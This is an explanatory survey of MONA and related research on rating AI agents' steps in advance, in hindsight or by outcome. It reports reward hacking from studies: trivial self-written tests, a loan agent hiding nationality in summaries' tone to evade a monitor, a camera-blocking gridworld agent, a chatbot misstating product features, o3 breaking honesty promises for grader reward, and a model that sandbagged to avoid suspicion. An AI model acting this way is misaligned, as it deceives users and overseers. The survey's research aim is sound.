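Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards one and two steps later, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over possible outcomes. A(s, a) is the *approval*, the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the agent's prospects.

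In ordinary training, the learning algorithm estimates the future term from the rewards that followed the action. Under MONA, the overseer supplies that term without seeing what followed. In the take-or-invest game, an overseer who expects the agent to collect would add 5 points to the score for investing, so even a myopic learner would invest.

The overseer can put a lot of effort into the forecast, for example by commissioning research or asking the agent to explain its action. But the agent can learn to write persuasive explanations for bad actions. The forecast must not use the action's real consequences, because that would let later rewards influence the agent again.

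If the forecasts match the best policy's future returns, MONA finds the best policy, so everything depends on how good the forecasts are.

### What the agent has a reason to influence

*MONA* includes a theorem about incentives. An agent has a *control incentive* on something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. The researchers find these incentives by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The agent has a control incentive on anything that lies on a path from its action to a score it is trained to maximize.

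In ordinary training, an action can affect every later situation in the run, and every reward counts, so the agent has a control incentive on all of those situations and rewards. Under MONA, only the score for the current action counts, so the agent has a control incentive on the situation in which it receives that score, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later situation or reward.

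The proof takes only a few lines if one accepts the diagram, but the theorem's scope is limited. The agent still has a reason to influence the approval, for instance by making a bad action look promising to the overseer. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, and a model can have other tendencies. It might carry out a long hack because of a "character" it acquired elsewhere in training, or because each step happened to look good to the overseer.

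### Writing tests and then code

The two methods were compared in three settings. In each setting, they used the same scores and differed only in whether later rewards influenced earlier actions.

In the first setting, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored each test for whether it was valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. The code's score was mostly the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. The researchers trained on 649 problems, evaluated on 500, and repeated the training with ten random seeds per method.

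With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward rose, but it did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. The agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Both agents tried the hack during training, but MONA didn't reinforce it.

A simplified calculation shows why. The test-writing score counted a tenth as much as the code score. Suppose the agent's code would pass 70% of a thorough set of tests and all of a trivial set.

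| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Credit for the tests, ordinary | Credit for the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Trivial | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training rewards the trivial tests 0.30 points more than the thorough ones. MONA gives both sets the same credit, so it doesn't push the agent toward either. If one of the ten thorough tests had a wrong expected answer, the scoring model's instructions would have it give that test 0.3 instead of 1, and the credit for the set would fall to 0.093. This is a small version of the bias against useful steps, because harder tests are easier to get wrong and the score doesn't include their benefit. The MONA agent wrote varied tests anyway, presumably because the original model already tended to.

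The setting was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for training to improve it, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They say this subtly affected what the model tried and learned.

### Deciding on loans

In the second setting, the same model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A separate copy of the model penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality.

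The researchers made up the applications so that nationality would be tempting to use. They first marked applicants as creditworthy if their income exceeded their expenses, then reversed the right answer for 30% of all applications. After that, they assigned Welsh nationality to everyone who should be accepted and English nationality to everyone else. Comparing income with expenses therefore gave the right answer 70% of the time, while nationality gave it every time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

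Over five seeds, the MONA agent scored about that much. The ordinary agent scored higher, which should have been impossible without using nationality, yet the monitor almost never objected to its summaries. It had learned to convey nationality through their tone. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, keeping the right answer the same. The ordinary agent's results got much worse, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

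The penalty may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide what it was doing. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed nationality only through the tone. They think this happened because the model rarely mentioned nationality even before this training, which made it more likely to discover the indirect method.

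The researchers also checked whether the hack took two steps. They gave the ordinary agent's summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini, which training didn't change, and let it decide. Early in training, the frozen copy earned nearly as much from these summaries as the agent did, so the agent was mostly exploiting the way the original model reads. Later, the agent did much better than the frozen copy, which suggests that it had learned to write summaries in a code that it could read better than the frozen copy could.

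### How far ahead the agent can safely look

The third setting was a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move. The designers wanted it to push in one box, and the run ended when the camera saw a box go in. But the agent could block the camera with a box, then push both boxes in for 2 points.

This setting was simple enough to allow varying how far ahead the agent looked. With a horizon of M steps, the agent counts the real rewards for the next M steps and the overseer's forecast for everything after that. A horizon of 1 gives MONA, and a horizon as long as the run gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

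Suppose that pushing in one box takes 6 moves and the hack takes 20, with no box going in before move 14. Without any forecast, the agent would compare these totals:

| Horizon | One box, camera working | Both boxes, camera blocked | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moves | −0.03 | −0.03 | Neither |
| 10 moves | 0.94 | −0.10 | The intended behavior |
| 20 moves | 0.94 | 1.80 | The hack |

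The experiment showed the same three outcomes. Without forecasts, agents with short horizons failed at the task, and agents with long horizons hacked. With accurate forecasts, agents with short horizons no longer failed, and even an agent with a horizon of 1 did what the designers wanted.

However, such an agent needs very accurate forecasts. In the example, moving one square closer to the finish instead of one square farther saves two moves, which is worth only 0.02 points. If the overseer's forecasts have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the wrong move looks better about 44% of the time. An agent with a longer horizon can see the actual point awarded for the box, which is much larger than these errors.

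The researchers found this when they added random noise to the forecasts. With noisier forecasts, an agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, and a longer horizon made it more likely to find the hack. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good results without hacking. But when the errors were almost as large as the reward for a box, agents hacked more than they did with no forecasts.

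The safe range also depends on how complicated the hack is. In a variant where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. A designer can't rely on this, because nobody knows in advance how many steps a hack will take.

A longer horizon doesn't always raise the reward. *MONA* gives a three-step example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that is better over two steps is far worse over three. The researchers therefore treat the link between horizon, performance and risk as a rule of thumb. They also couldn't prove that a short horizon rules out any particular class of hacks.

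They also trained small neural networks in the grid, with similar results. In one test, they took a network that always hacked and continued training it with MONA. It unlearned the hack about as quickly as a new network learned the intended behavior, which suggests that MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

### When the forecast comes from playing out the task

Forecasting is difficult, and rollouts seem like an easy substitute. The overseer could let a frozen model finish the task from the current step and use the result as the approval. The agent couldn't coordinate with its own later actions, since the frozen model would take the remaining steps.

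In the loan setting, this brought the hacking back. The frozen model based a decision on each summary, and the agent's summary scored well if that decision matched the biased answers. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, and the frozen model responded to it. The scoring gave the agent an incentive to steer the frozen model, even though the two didn't have to plan together.

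*MONA* lists six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main limitation or risk |
|---|---|
| Predicts how she would finish the task herself | Rejects any plan that she couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Rejects plans whose benefit she can't see |
| Delegates the prediction to a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Forecasters may notice a hack and predict success without warning her |
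| Finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | The agent may nudge her into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the run continue for real and uses its rewards | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers used the second method in the table for their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases, since people can often evaluate a plan that they couldn't carry out. They left it to others to test whether the whole ordering is correct.

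This is a problem for several remedies for biased step scores. In both the simulated conversations in *CollabLLM* and the rollouts behind many process reward models, the trained agent can influence the results through whoever continues the run. The loan experiment doesn't show that every such score leads to hacking, because its final reward was biased on purpose, and rollouts that end in a correct answer to a math problem leave less to exploit. But when the final evaluation is flawed, scoring steps by rollouts can pass the flaw back to every step.

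### The strategies that MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA learns only what seems good to the overseer in advance. It therefore doesn't learn harmful strategies that she can't foresee, but it also misses excellent ones, such as AlphaGo's move 37. The researchers accept this limitation. They say MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training and makes sense only where the measured reward isn't fully trustworthy.

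Whether it is worth giving up strategies that nobody can foresee depends on how much a good one gains and how much a hack loses. Suppose a good one gains 1 unit and a hack loses 20. Giving up all such strategies is then worthwhile if more than 1 in 21 of them, or about 5%, are hacks. If a hack loses only as much as a good strategy gains, giving them up is worthwhile only if more than half are hacks.

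MONA doesn't limit the agent to what a person could do. The agent can work faster than its overseer, or find a new plan and explain it to her. It can also remove the tax module if she expects the rebuilt version to be better. But MONA corrects the bias against useful steps only to the extent that the overseer can see their use. If she can't tell how well the agent will rebuild the module, her forecast will be low and the agent will learn to keep the old one.

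The method also does nothing to prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding experiment, the agent could have written a program that recognized the test cases instead of solving the problem. A penalty for long programs discouraged this, but MONA wouldn't have. The researchers argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent, though they call this a pragmatic argument rather than a proof.

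### Choosing the step size and the horizon

*MONA* advises designers to make each step small enough that the agent couldn't do unacceptable damage within it, because the method offers no protection within a step. Subject to that limit, a step should be the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. Many tasks have natural steps, such as a turn in a conversation or a single request to a website.

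A step can be quite long for a weak agent but may have to be very short for a much more capable one, and the researchers don't know how short. Treating an entire session on a copy of the web shop as one step would therefore be risky with a very capable agent.

Lengthening the horizon, like enlarging the steps, generally makes the agent more capable and gives it more opportunity to hack. When the horizon is above 1, the agent's later actions affect the credit for its current one, and rewards beyond the horizon still shape those later actions. Distant rewards can therefore indirectly influence the current action. The researchers consider this influence hard to predict but probably less harmful than optimizing for distant rewards directly.

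The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the rewards before it did serious harm, and they advised trying better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare disguised failures of some safety property and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

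They also warned against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary training, because an agent can learn to avoid detection instead of stopping the behavior. They compared this to a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive. The loan experiment only partly supports the warning, because the agent hid its use of nationality even when the monitor rewarded mentioning it.

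### Replications and extensions

The researchers also tested two agents bidding against each other in a series of auctions, but the results were inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to teach them to compete. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several kinds of coordination and earned more when they did, but they eventually went back to competing, so there was no lasting coordination for MONA to prevent. The researchers blame the more complicated training setup, which had two learning agents and much longer runs.

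*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) seems to be the only published follow-up experiment, and it uses the grid and its camera. Heath confirmed the published numbers using data the original team had released, but did not independently repeat the neural-network training. The ordinary neural network ended up hacking in 91.5% of runs and behaving as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs.

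In the original experiment, the forecasts came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. Heath replaced them with forecasts from two simple learned models. One predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behavior, and the other predicted how likely it was to lead to the hack. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

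As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. That run had only 1,536 training steps, enough for about 30 full-length episodes, while the original experiments used around a million steps. Most of the results also come from a single seed. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or started hacking, so the experiment doesn't settle whether learned forecasts are good enough.

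This design also requires someone to label which behavior counts as a hack, so that the model that predicts hacking can be trained. But MONA's main attraction is that it should work when nobody can provide those labels. A more informative test would train the forecasts on judgments of which actions look useful, made by ordinary people who haven't been told about the hack, and then train the agent for much longer.

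Caleb Biddulph, who co-authored MONA, has since worked on another way to keep an agent's strategies understandable. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) raise a model's reward by rewriting its instructions instead of changing its weights. In settings with exploitable rewards, the improved instructions described the hacks in plain language. Deleting those passages made the model behave better and preserved its legitimate gains. Unlike MONA, this approach lets the model find hacks and relies on someone recognizing them afterward, so it might keep a useful strategy that no overseer would have predicted, if a reader can tell it from a hack.

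There appears to be no public report of a company using MONA to train a deployed agent. Standard RLHF for single chatbot replies is already close to MONA, since later turns don't affect the credit a reply gets. MONA would make the most difference for agents that take many steps, where developers have more to gain from letting later rewards count.

Developers may limit the horizon anyway, for practical reasons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, Rohin Shah, MONA's senior author, said he expected reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most", not over a year. By default, he expects such training to produce systems that seek reward within that period, not systems whose long-term ambitions would lead them to seize power, though he doesn't rule those out. Even a week is far longer than MONA's single step, and an agent could complete many multi-step hacks in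 that time.

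## Choosing between ratings in advance, ratings in hindsight and outcomes

An overseer who uses MONA has to rate an action before seeing what it leads to. For some actions, that means giving up useful evidence that is easy to get. For example, when an agent sends an email, the reply often shows within a day whether the email was a good idea.

Suppose the web shop's agent also buys the shop's cardboard boxes, and the owner wants to pay less for them. The agent could ask the supplier for a discount. It could ask whether delivery on Tuesdays would be cheaper, which sounds pointless unless you know that the supplier's truck passes by half empty that day. Or it could ask the supplier to raise the list price by 25% and then take 20% off. Since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, the shop would pay the same as before, but the invoice would show a large discount.

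| Email | Saving the reviewer expects | Discount on the invoice | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a discount | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Asks about Tuesday delivery | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Asks for a higher list price and a discount | 0% | 20% | 0% |

If the reviewer rates each email *in advance*, the agent learns to ask for a discount, because she would prefer the second email only if she knew about the truck. Rating in advance discourages good actions whose benefit the reviewer can't foresee, and it reinforces bad ones that sound sensible.

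With an *outcome reward*, the agent is rewarded for the discount on the invoice and nobody judges the email, so the agent learns the list-price trick. The owner only needs to know whether the reward measures what he wants, but in this case it doesn't. Outcome rewards can also discourage a sound first email if a later mistake ruins the deal.

With a *hindsight rating*, the reviewer reads the whole exchange before rating the email. She gives the Tuesday question the highest rating if she compares the new price with the old one, but rewards the trick if she only glances at the invoice. She no longer has to know about the truck in advance, but she has to work out how much the email contributed to the result. She gives a good question a low rating if the truck is full that week, and a useless email a high one if it happens to arrive just before a price cut.

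### Ngo and Shah on approval and reward

In 2020, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued publicly against myopic training, and Rohin Shah defended it. Ngo's first objection was that an overseer who rates actions in advance has to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more, because she has to predict every mechanism she wants it to use, including those it could have discovered for itself. AlphaGo's developers only needed a program to determine who had won. Ngo thought that having to understand the advantages of each move first would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

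Shah replied that someone has to predict the long-term effects, since nobody can wait 100 years to rate an action. If the overseer doesn't, the agent will, and there is no good way to ensure that the agent chooses what people would consider good. Ngo accepted that plans spanning decades require predictions either way. But he expected most training to happen in simulation, where it is easy to play out a task, and thought developers could reward deployed agents for results that appear after a week or a month. An overseer rating an email to a box supplier, for example, could easily wait for the reply.

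Ngo's second objection was that approval can recreate the incentives of an ordinary reward. Write M(s, a) for the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. A myopic agent trained on M has the same best policy as a far-sighted agent with the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M available in the next situation).

This is the definition of Q* rearranged, with M in place of Q*. In the take-or-invest game, a well-informed overseer rates investing 4 and collecting 5. With no discounting, the equivalent reward for investing is 4 − 5 = −1, the same as the game's own reward. The myopic agent therefore has as much reason to plan ahead as the far-sighted one, because it has to work out which actions will earn approval.

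Ngo gave the example of an agent that collects berries. If it earns a reward for each berry, it has a reason to acquire power and resources, because they help it collect more. It has the same reason if its overseer instead approves of whatever she expects to produce more berries.

Shah agreed that perfect approval can be converted into a perfect reward, at least when there are few actions, and that myopic training needn't produce an agent that thinks only in the short term. But he saw no point in the conversion, because the overseer has already worked out which actions deserve credit and the agent would have to work this out again. Another participant objected that the formula doesn't show that an agent will seek power, since it also turns random scores into a reward, and an agent that follows random scores has no particular tendency to seek power. On this view, whether an agent tends to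 seek power depends on how the overseer arrives at her scores.

Shah mainly argued that small errors in a reward can give an agent an incentive to do something catastrophic, while small errors in approval probably won't. He mentioned a boat-racing agent that went in circles because circling earned it more reward. A person rating the boat's actions wouldn't have approved. Similarly, an overseer who saw an agent trying to take over the world to collect berries would disapprove. Ngo answered that someone who sets rewards can penalize such behavior too, if she notices it. Shah thought people are better at approving of actions than at setting rewards. Ngo thought this was true mainly of tasks where people already know what the agent should do.

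They mainly disagreed about whether people can rate an action by anything other than its expected results. Shah thought they often do. Most people reject killing one person to use their organs to save five others, and he doubted that they reach this judgment by predicting outcomes. He also hoped that AI assistance would make the overseer more capable than the agent, for example if a second AI argued against the agent's proposals. Ngo expected that overseers of a competent agent would still mostly have to predict results.

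The list-price trick supports Shah's view. A reviewer approves of the email if she asks whether it will increase the discount on the invoice, but not if she asks whether she would want it sent in the shop's name. The second question brings in information that the reward lacks. But neither question helps her see the value of asking about Tuesdays, which supports Ngo's point about cost.

### Rating each step after seeing the run

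Shah pointed out that the overseer can let the run finish and then rate each action separately. Ngo called this *semi-myopia*. The AI still learns about each action only from that action's score, but the overseer doesn't have to guess what followed.

Ngo agreed that this reduces the problem, but argued that it also brings back the incentive to manipulate the overseer. If ten actions together mislead her into thinking the result is wonderful, she rates all ten highly, and training reinforces the whole plan. Shah accepted that anyone worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions should rate them before the run gets that far. The loan experiment in *MONA* later provided an example, in which the hack returned when the approval came from playing out the task.

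Ngo doubted that even rating actions in advance would prevent manipulation. He imagined an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favor of AI. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If she predicts it in detail, the propaganda may influence her before the AI has written it. If she can't predict plans in that much detail, she also can't approve other plans that depend on details, such as making the right nuts and bolts for a rocket months before anyone needs them.

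Ngo thought it unlikely that a reviewer's predictions would be good enough for building rockets but too poor for recreating propaganda. That may be too pessimistic for engineering, where a reviewer can often check a bolt against a drawing without predicting what the AI will say to her.

### The case for supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, then at the research organization Ought, argue in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* that many important tasks have no results to learn from. Someone who wants an AI to forecast a vaccine's effects over several decades can't wait to see if the forecast was right, but can check how the AI arrived at it.

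People already trust some work because they understand how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. A person deciding whether to take iron supplements can check that an AI looked for randomized trials, used studies of similar people and discarded the badly flawed ones.

Stuhlmüller and Byun's other reason is that capable systems trained on outcomes will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the work. But they concede that training a whole system on the final result can almost always improve its score on any single measure. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones.

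They also describe designs that combine the two. A business adviser could imitate decisions that look good to people in advance, then use predicted results to choose among options that look about equally good. A similar scheme would work for the box supplier. The reviewer rejects any email she wouldn't want the agent to send, and the remaining emails are judged by the invoice. This rules out the list-price trick and still lets the agent discover the Tuesday discount. It would fail if the trick took several emails that each looked acceptable.

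### What it costs to understand one step

Byrnes agrees that rating proposals before anyone carries them out solves one narrow problem. It prevents the AI from gradually learning to seek power by being rewarded when a small, unnoticed grab for influence leads to a better result. But in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he argues that this method could limit the AI so much that it never accomplishes anything significant.

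Byrnes asks readers to imagine an employee who believes that the world will end whenever she presses Send, and that her boss will then judge only whether the email looked like a good idea. Even a lazy employee normally cares a little about the reply, since she'll have to deal with it. This employee doesn't, so the project depends entirely on the boss's judgment. But the boss lacks context because she hasn't been doing the work. Byrnes expects the project to go worse than if the boss did it herself, unless her audits nearly redo much of it.

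The amount of work auditing takes depends on how it is arranged. Suppose a project has 200 steps and a different auditor checks each of ten randomly chosen ones. On average, half of the project comes before each chosen step. If understanding a step means redoing everything before it, the ten audits together take as much work as five whole projects. If reading the earlier work takes a tenth as long as doing it, they take as much as half a project. A single auditor who follows the project throughout covers each part only once, so even redoing all of it takes no more work than one project.

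The agent could summarize the earlier work for her, but it would then be writing part of the evidence she uses to rate it. If she rates in hindsight, she gets some of the missing context from another source, such as the supplier's reply, which mentions the truck.

Byrnes thought in 2023 that the disadvantage might be zero or even negative for the AIs of that time, because they weren't very good at figuring things out. He expected it to become very large as they improved. As with his argument about the laser standard, this may not hold for language models.

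### When hindsight helps

An experiment with shopping advice shows how much hindsight can change a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small language models to advise customers who were choosing among three products and couldn't see the products' features. Some models learned from ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation, and others from ratings given after a simulated purchase, when the customer found out whether the product met a stated requirement.

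When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the actual benefit to them fell below zero. In one case, a customer wanted 8K resolution, which none of the three products had. The chatbot claimed that two of them had it, while the model trained with hindsight said that none did.

The researchers then had 200 people use the two kinds of chatbot. The benefit in the table is −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

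| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ratings right after the conversation were nearly identical, so they gave no hint of which chatbot was harming its users.

The simulated result here didn't depend on the agent's wording, unlike the rollouts in the loan experiment. The chatbot could influence what a customer bought, but not whether the product had 8K resolution. Hindsight is therefore safest when it reveals facts that the agent can't change. A supplier's reply only partly meets this condition, because the agent's emails influence it.

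The evidence comes only from short consultations. Language models provided the ratings used in training, the study with people covered ten shopping scenarios, and customers rated whole conversations rather than single actions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages may need more elaborate simulations.

### How much a final result can teach

When the outcome is trustworthy, the main remaining worry about outcome rewards is that an AI learns too little from one number at the end of a run. Jia and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it learns nearly as much from that number as from a reward for every step. In their proof, a step's reward is its actual contribution to the total, not a reviewer's forecast.

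Their method finds step rewards that add up to the observed totals, then trains a policy on them. With high probability, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps in a run, n is the number of runs, |R| is the number of candidate reward models and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C measures how well the data covers the policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some situation and how often the data contains it.

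Errors that cancel out in the observed runs need not do damage in new ones. Suppose runs can start in two ways, reach the same situation and then end in two ways. If the fitted rewards overrate one start by 1 point but get every total right, they must underrate both endings by 1 point, and so must overrate the other start by 1 point. The errors then cancel in all four combinations.

The theorem assumes that the runs come from a fixed dataset, that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward model is among the candidates, and that the data covers the policy well enough. The data can cover the policy well without including every possible run. For example, if each of 20 steps has two options and the actions in the data were chosen at random, C is at most 2, even though each complete run appears only about once in a million runs.

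With language models, however, runs that diverge may never reach the same situation again, because the situation often includes all the text so far. Jia and colleagues note that C then essentially becomes the ratio for whole runs, which can grow exponentially with their length. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for many of the models that people now train on outcomes.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that replacing step rewards with run totals introduces one extra factor of H, the length of a run, and that no method can avoid this. For a given error, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to H⁴, so doubling the length requires 16 times as many runs.

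Ren and Xie show that learning may take about 2^H runs if a run of H steps counts as a success only when every step succeeds. This is like guessing the setting of a lock with 20 two-way switches, which has about a million combinations. A software repair that fails if any one edit is wrong is closer to this case than to one where the outcome is a sum of the steps' scores. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that learning from outcomes can also be exponentially harder when the agent gathers its own data, even in a two-step problem.

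Even without an exponential gap, learning from outcomes can require much more data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that training a model to check n-step reasoning takes about n/ln n times as many examples from outcomes as from step labels, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

Lightman and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by using a large reward model to label a small model's math solutions, either step by step or as a whole. They also tried checking only the final answer. Step labels worked best with every amount of data tested. Checking final answers worked worst, partly because some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

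Step scores help only if they favor the right actions. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that agents that add up their step scores are sure to get the best outcome only if the actions with the highest expected totals are also the best for the outcome. Even a tie between a better and a worse action can break this guarantee, because the agent may pick the worse one.

### When the agent looks for high scores

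Training often turns people's ratings into a learned score, which the agent then tries to maximize. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) used simulated robots to measure what happens as an agent searches harder for high scores. Their planner starts from a policy that imitates earlier behavior, generates 256 variations on the policy's next few moves and scores each one. Searching harder means giving more weight to the highest-scoring variations.

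In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. The imitating policy succeeded in all 10 runs without any search. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips to train the score. The planner opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search on this score, but failed in all 20 with hard search because the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. Yet the score had agreed with 97% of the human judgments held back for testing, more than any other score in the study.

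The problem seems to come from the 55 pairs that the rater couldn't tell apart. The planner chooses among similar plans, so it depends on exactly the close comparisons that people find difficult. When the researchers instead ranked all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs.

Choosing the top-scoring plan is risky because errors in the scores can cancel the gain. The top plan of 256 typically scores about three standard deviations above the average, but in the worst case, errors can reduce the true gain by √255 ≈ 16 times their own standard deviation. Picking the top plan is therefore guaranteed to help only if the standard deviation of the errors is less than about a fifth of that of the scores.

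Hard search did improve results when the robot had to open a window, and with the true reward it helped or did no harm on most tasks. With a learned score, collecting comparisons of the planner's own attempts helped most. When half of 500 simulated comparisons came from these attempts, hard search opened the drawer in 80% of runs (8 of 10), up from 55% (11 of 20). Designers should therefore test a learned score on the actions their agent proposes, since its accuracy on other examples may be a poor guide to its accuracy on those actions.

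A language model can also learn to aim for what it thinks its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on made-up documents about what the model's grader rewarded. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and others learned the reverse. The researchers then gave the copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

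A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, but 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests increased the average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These experiments didn't compare kinds of rating, so they don't show that ratings in advance would prevent this. Christiano's Arthur is designed to aim for high ratings, so he is only as safe as those ratings. Shah's argument about small errors in approval is less reassuring if the agent looks for those errors.

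In 2020, Ngo conceded that if an agent can raise its own score at certain moments, ordinary training encourages it to seek out those moments, while myopic training generally doesn't. He thought, though, that agents were very unlikely to stumble on ways to tamper with their training. But Højmark and colleagues cite a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution to avoid suspicion. The model didn't tamper with its training, but the case makes protection against multi-step cheating more valuable than it seemed in 2020.

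The choice of rating depends mainly on when the result arrives, whether the agent can influence how the result looks, and how well the overseer understands the agent's steps.

| Conditions | Suitable rating | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable check settles the result, and the agent can't tamper with it | Outcome reward | Long runs may need far more data |
| The result arrives soon and reveals facts that the agent can't change | Hindsight rating | Luck can distort the rating of a single action |
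| The result arrives too late or never, but the overseer understands the method | Rating in advance | She may reject good steps whose benefit she can't foresee |
| The agent could fake the result or mislead the overseer over several steps | Rating in advance, without playing out the task | Persuasive explanations, and the cost of learning the context |
| The outcome measure is mostly sound, but some actions are clearly unacceptable | Veto in advance, then outcome reward | Hacks that consist of acceptable steps |
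| The agent could fake the result, and the overseer can't judge the steps | None of these alone | The task needs smaller steps, a better check or tighter limits on the agent |

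## Testing a step-by-step grader for tool-using agents

An agent that browses websites, edits code or runs commands can take hundreds of steps, and people can't rate them all during training. When NVIDIA hired experts to label the steps of computer-using agents, a single task took a person 5 to 20 hours. Developers can score the finished task automatically, for example by running tests on the repaired program, but scores for individual steps usually come from another model. Any bias this grader has against failing tests or backups then affects the agent's training.

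### How models score an agent's steps

Scoring only the finished task gives an agent little to learn from early in training. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model in two text-based environments. ALFWorld sets household tasks, such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. WebShop is a simulated store where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. The agent made eight attempts at each task. In the first round, all eight failed on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of 16 WebShop tasks, so there was no way to tell from the outcomes of those tasks which steps had been useful.

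The researchers got step scores from Jev, a commercial *decision model*, which answers a yes/no question with a probability instead of text. After each attempt, they gave Jev the log and asked whether each step had made progress toward completing the task. A step's credit was

(its score − the average score of all steps in the eight attempts) / the standard deviation of those scores.

During training, the researchers added this myopic credit to the usual credit for the outcome. On ALFWorld, the success rate rose from 66.3% to 90.0%. On WebShop, where they had to change the formula, it rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. Jev's scores cost less than $20 per training run.

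A simple rule didn't work as a substitute for Jev's scores. It gave 0 to any step that was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier one, and 1 to every other step. The agent learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects, which earned 1s without advancing the task. After 60 rounds of training it solved 11.4% of tasks, compared with 37.1% for outcome rewards alone and 72.1% with Jev's scores, although each figure comes from a single run.

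Checking individual steps can also reveal faults that don't show in the agent's final reply. *trajectory-judge* (2026) found that a model missed such faults when it read only the user's request and the reply, but could find them when told to check each step.

### What the grader sees and what it is asked

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Jev to choose actions, judge recorded ones and supply scores for training. When choosing actions, it solved only 42.9% of ALFWorld tasks. It completed 70.8% of tasks with two goals that it could meet in either order, but 14.7% of tasks where one goal had to come first, such as heating a mug before putting it on a table.

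When Jev stood at the destination with an object it still had to clean, heat or cool, it gave a 63.8% probability to putting the object down and 14.6% to the steps it should have taken first. Removing the destination from the goal raised the probability of those steps to 77.6%. Jev could identify the right step but favored the one that achieved something visible.

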